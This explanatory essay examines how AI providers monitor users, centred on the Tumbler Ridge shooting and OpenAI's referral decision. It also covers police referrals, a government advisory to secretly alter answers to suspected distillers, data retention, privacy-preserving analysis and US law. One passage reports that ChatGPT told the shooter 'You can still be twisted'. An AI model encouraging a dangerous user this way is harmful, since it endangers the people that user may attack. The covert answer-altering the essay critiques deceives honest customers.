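About a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and some of them wanted to alert Canadian police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, so it has an interest in the case, but OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Edelson also cites OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

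On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (The New York Times, 2026) and shot herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed, and gave the police that account too.

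O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, says OpenAI had already brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and relaxed its referral criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the newer criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

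In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its exchanges with the shooter, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, as The Canadian Press reported in October 2026.

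The automated monitor worked in this case, flagging the right account almost eight months before the attack. The failures came afterwards, when OpenAI decided whether to contact the police and missed the link to the second account. The ban also had a drawback, because it ended activity on the one account that OpenAI knew to be dangerous while the user still had access to ChatGPT through an account that nobody was watching.

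It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because that depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, and OpenAI has not published the number. Referring ten accounts would have been a small burden, but with 10,000 the police would have had to look into thousands of people who never hurt anyone. Nobody can show what the police would have done with the report, either.

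### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it has not said which figures the report will include. Without data on outcomes, outsiders can't estimate how often a referral is wrong.

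In Florida, federal agents gave a sheriff's office two months of ChatGPT messages in which a 25-year-old man described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Officers visited her and learned that she had saved screenshots of his threats and harassment. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a report in *USA Today*. The screenshots gave the police a way to check the suspicion without relying on the ChatGPT messages.

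The other case is unresolved. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. If the lawyer is right, an appeal to OpenAI could restore the man's account, but it could not undo his time in custody.

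In both cases the police reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer objects to this. An investigator needs the replies too, because they might show that the user had asked for help with a story, or that the model had encouraged a real plan. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told the shooter, "You can still be twisted".

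Anthropic also reports users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports within six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for making them. One report concerned a user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A published threshold is especially useful when the company is judging a threat against its own staff.

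### Secretly altered answers

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, to make them less valuable for training. The advantage over a ban is that the operator doesn't immediately learn that the provider has found the accounts. Relays replace banned accounts quickly, but an operator who notices nothing keeps paying for poor data and may train a model on it.

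The objection is that the provider will also deceive honest customers. The agencies suggest looking for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, and for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. A start-up could match both on the day it launches a product. If flags are right 45% of the time, as in the worked example after two checks, more than half of the accounts given altered answers belong to innocent customers. Some of these customers may be checking a drug dose or writing software for a hospital.

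Relays make the problem worse. Their customers include academic researchers, so secretly altered answers could also end up in published research.

The benefit may also be smaller than it appears. The agencies report that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A large distiller may therefore discover the altered answers before a small business does and switch accounts, as it would after a ban.

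Whether a provider should alter its answers on suspicion depends on what it changes. Hiding the model's detailed reasoning, as OpenAI does, doesn't make an answer false, and the provider can announce that it does this. A harmless mark, such as an unusual but correct choice of words, might later help show that a laboratory had trained on the answers. Changing facts or introducing errors into code is much harder to justify. A provider would need to be nearly certain of its suspicion about an account before doing so, and with that much evidence it could ban the account instead.

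### What the provider reads, and for how long

Monitoring affects many more people than those a provider acts against. OpenAI's automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches files against known harmful ones. When the systems flag something, trained staff can review the exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns over time. OpenAI says these staff have limited access and must keep the material confidential, but it does not say in the same description how long it keeps what they read.

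Deleting logs quickly protects users from leaks, curious employees and later demands for the data, but it also limits how much activity a monitor can link. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, so by then a 30-day log would no longer have contained the first account's activity. A provider could still recognise a banned user who returns, without storing their old conversations, by keeping a scrambled record of their payment and device details and deleting the rest.

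Providers can answer some questions without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, shows analysts general patterns of use. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has the model describe each remaining group. An analyst might learn that several hundred accounts are producing the same kind of spam, even if each conversation looks harmless.

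Clio's protection depends on the model leaving out the right details and on the minimum size of a group. Urania, which Google researchers described in 2025, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It works by adding random noise, so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. In the strictest form, the guarantee is

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

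and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including or removing a conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

Both methods suit questions about trends or large campaigns. They are a poor way to find one dangerous person, because they are designed to hide anything that only one person does. To ban the members of a suspicious group, the provider has to trace the group back to accounts, and those users lose that protection.

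### Legal limits on sharing

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but the exceptions are broad. De Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, and protection of the provider's rights and property. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies to establish consent, although critics question whether that is legally enough. A provider may also make an emergency disclosure to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law does not clearly require such a disclosure, so each company largely sets its own threshold for making one.

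American providers must report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, but they don't have to search for it. That distinction has helped the law survive challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. If the government required a company to search, a court might treat the search as the government's own. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the clearing house between January and June 2026.

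Governments also ask providers for data. OpenAI's policy (2026) limits disclosure to valid legal process and good-faith emergencies. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. From that half-year to the next, requests for account information alone rose from 224 to 620, and requests for conversation content rose from 75 to 146. The longer a provider keeps data, the more governments can request, even if the provider's staff never look at it.

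### Narrow or wide monitoring?

De Mello Barreto argues that any monitoring the government requires should focus on the most serious threats, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of these threats. Rules could forbid bulk transfers of unflagged conversations, require data to be deleted after a fixed period, and stop the police from using it for other purposes. An independent board could check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue over improper access.

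The calculation above supports focusing narrowly on requests that hardly anyone makes innocently, where false flags should be rarer and the harm prevented could be vast. Narrow monitoring also leaves people freer to talk about an illness, a crime they have suffered or violent thoughts they want help with. If they expect a stranger to read such conversations, they may stop asking for help or move to a model on their own computer, where no provider can notice warning signs.

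But a monitor for biological weapons and infrastructure attacks would not have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. If it had picked up the conversations by accident, the limit on police use could have prevented a referral. Distillation and decomposition attacks are also hard to define in advance by their content, because they consist largely of ordinary requests. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that a duty to report only what a company happens to find may also encourage it not to look.

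A provider can vary how broadly it monitors for each purpose. To find distillers, it can compare payments, timing and volume across all accounts without staff reading anyone's conversations. To find threats of violence, it has to use software to examine what people write, but staff need to read only the conversations that a second check flags. The permitted responses can also differ. Strong evidence of distillation might justify closing an account and warning other providers, while calling the police would require a credible danger to someone's life.
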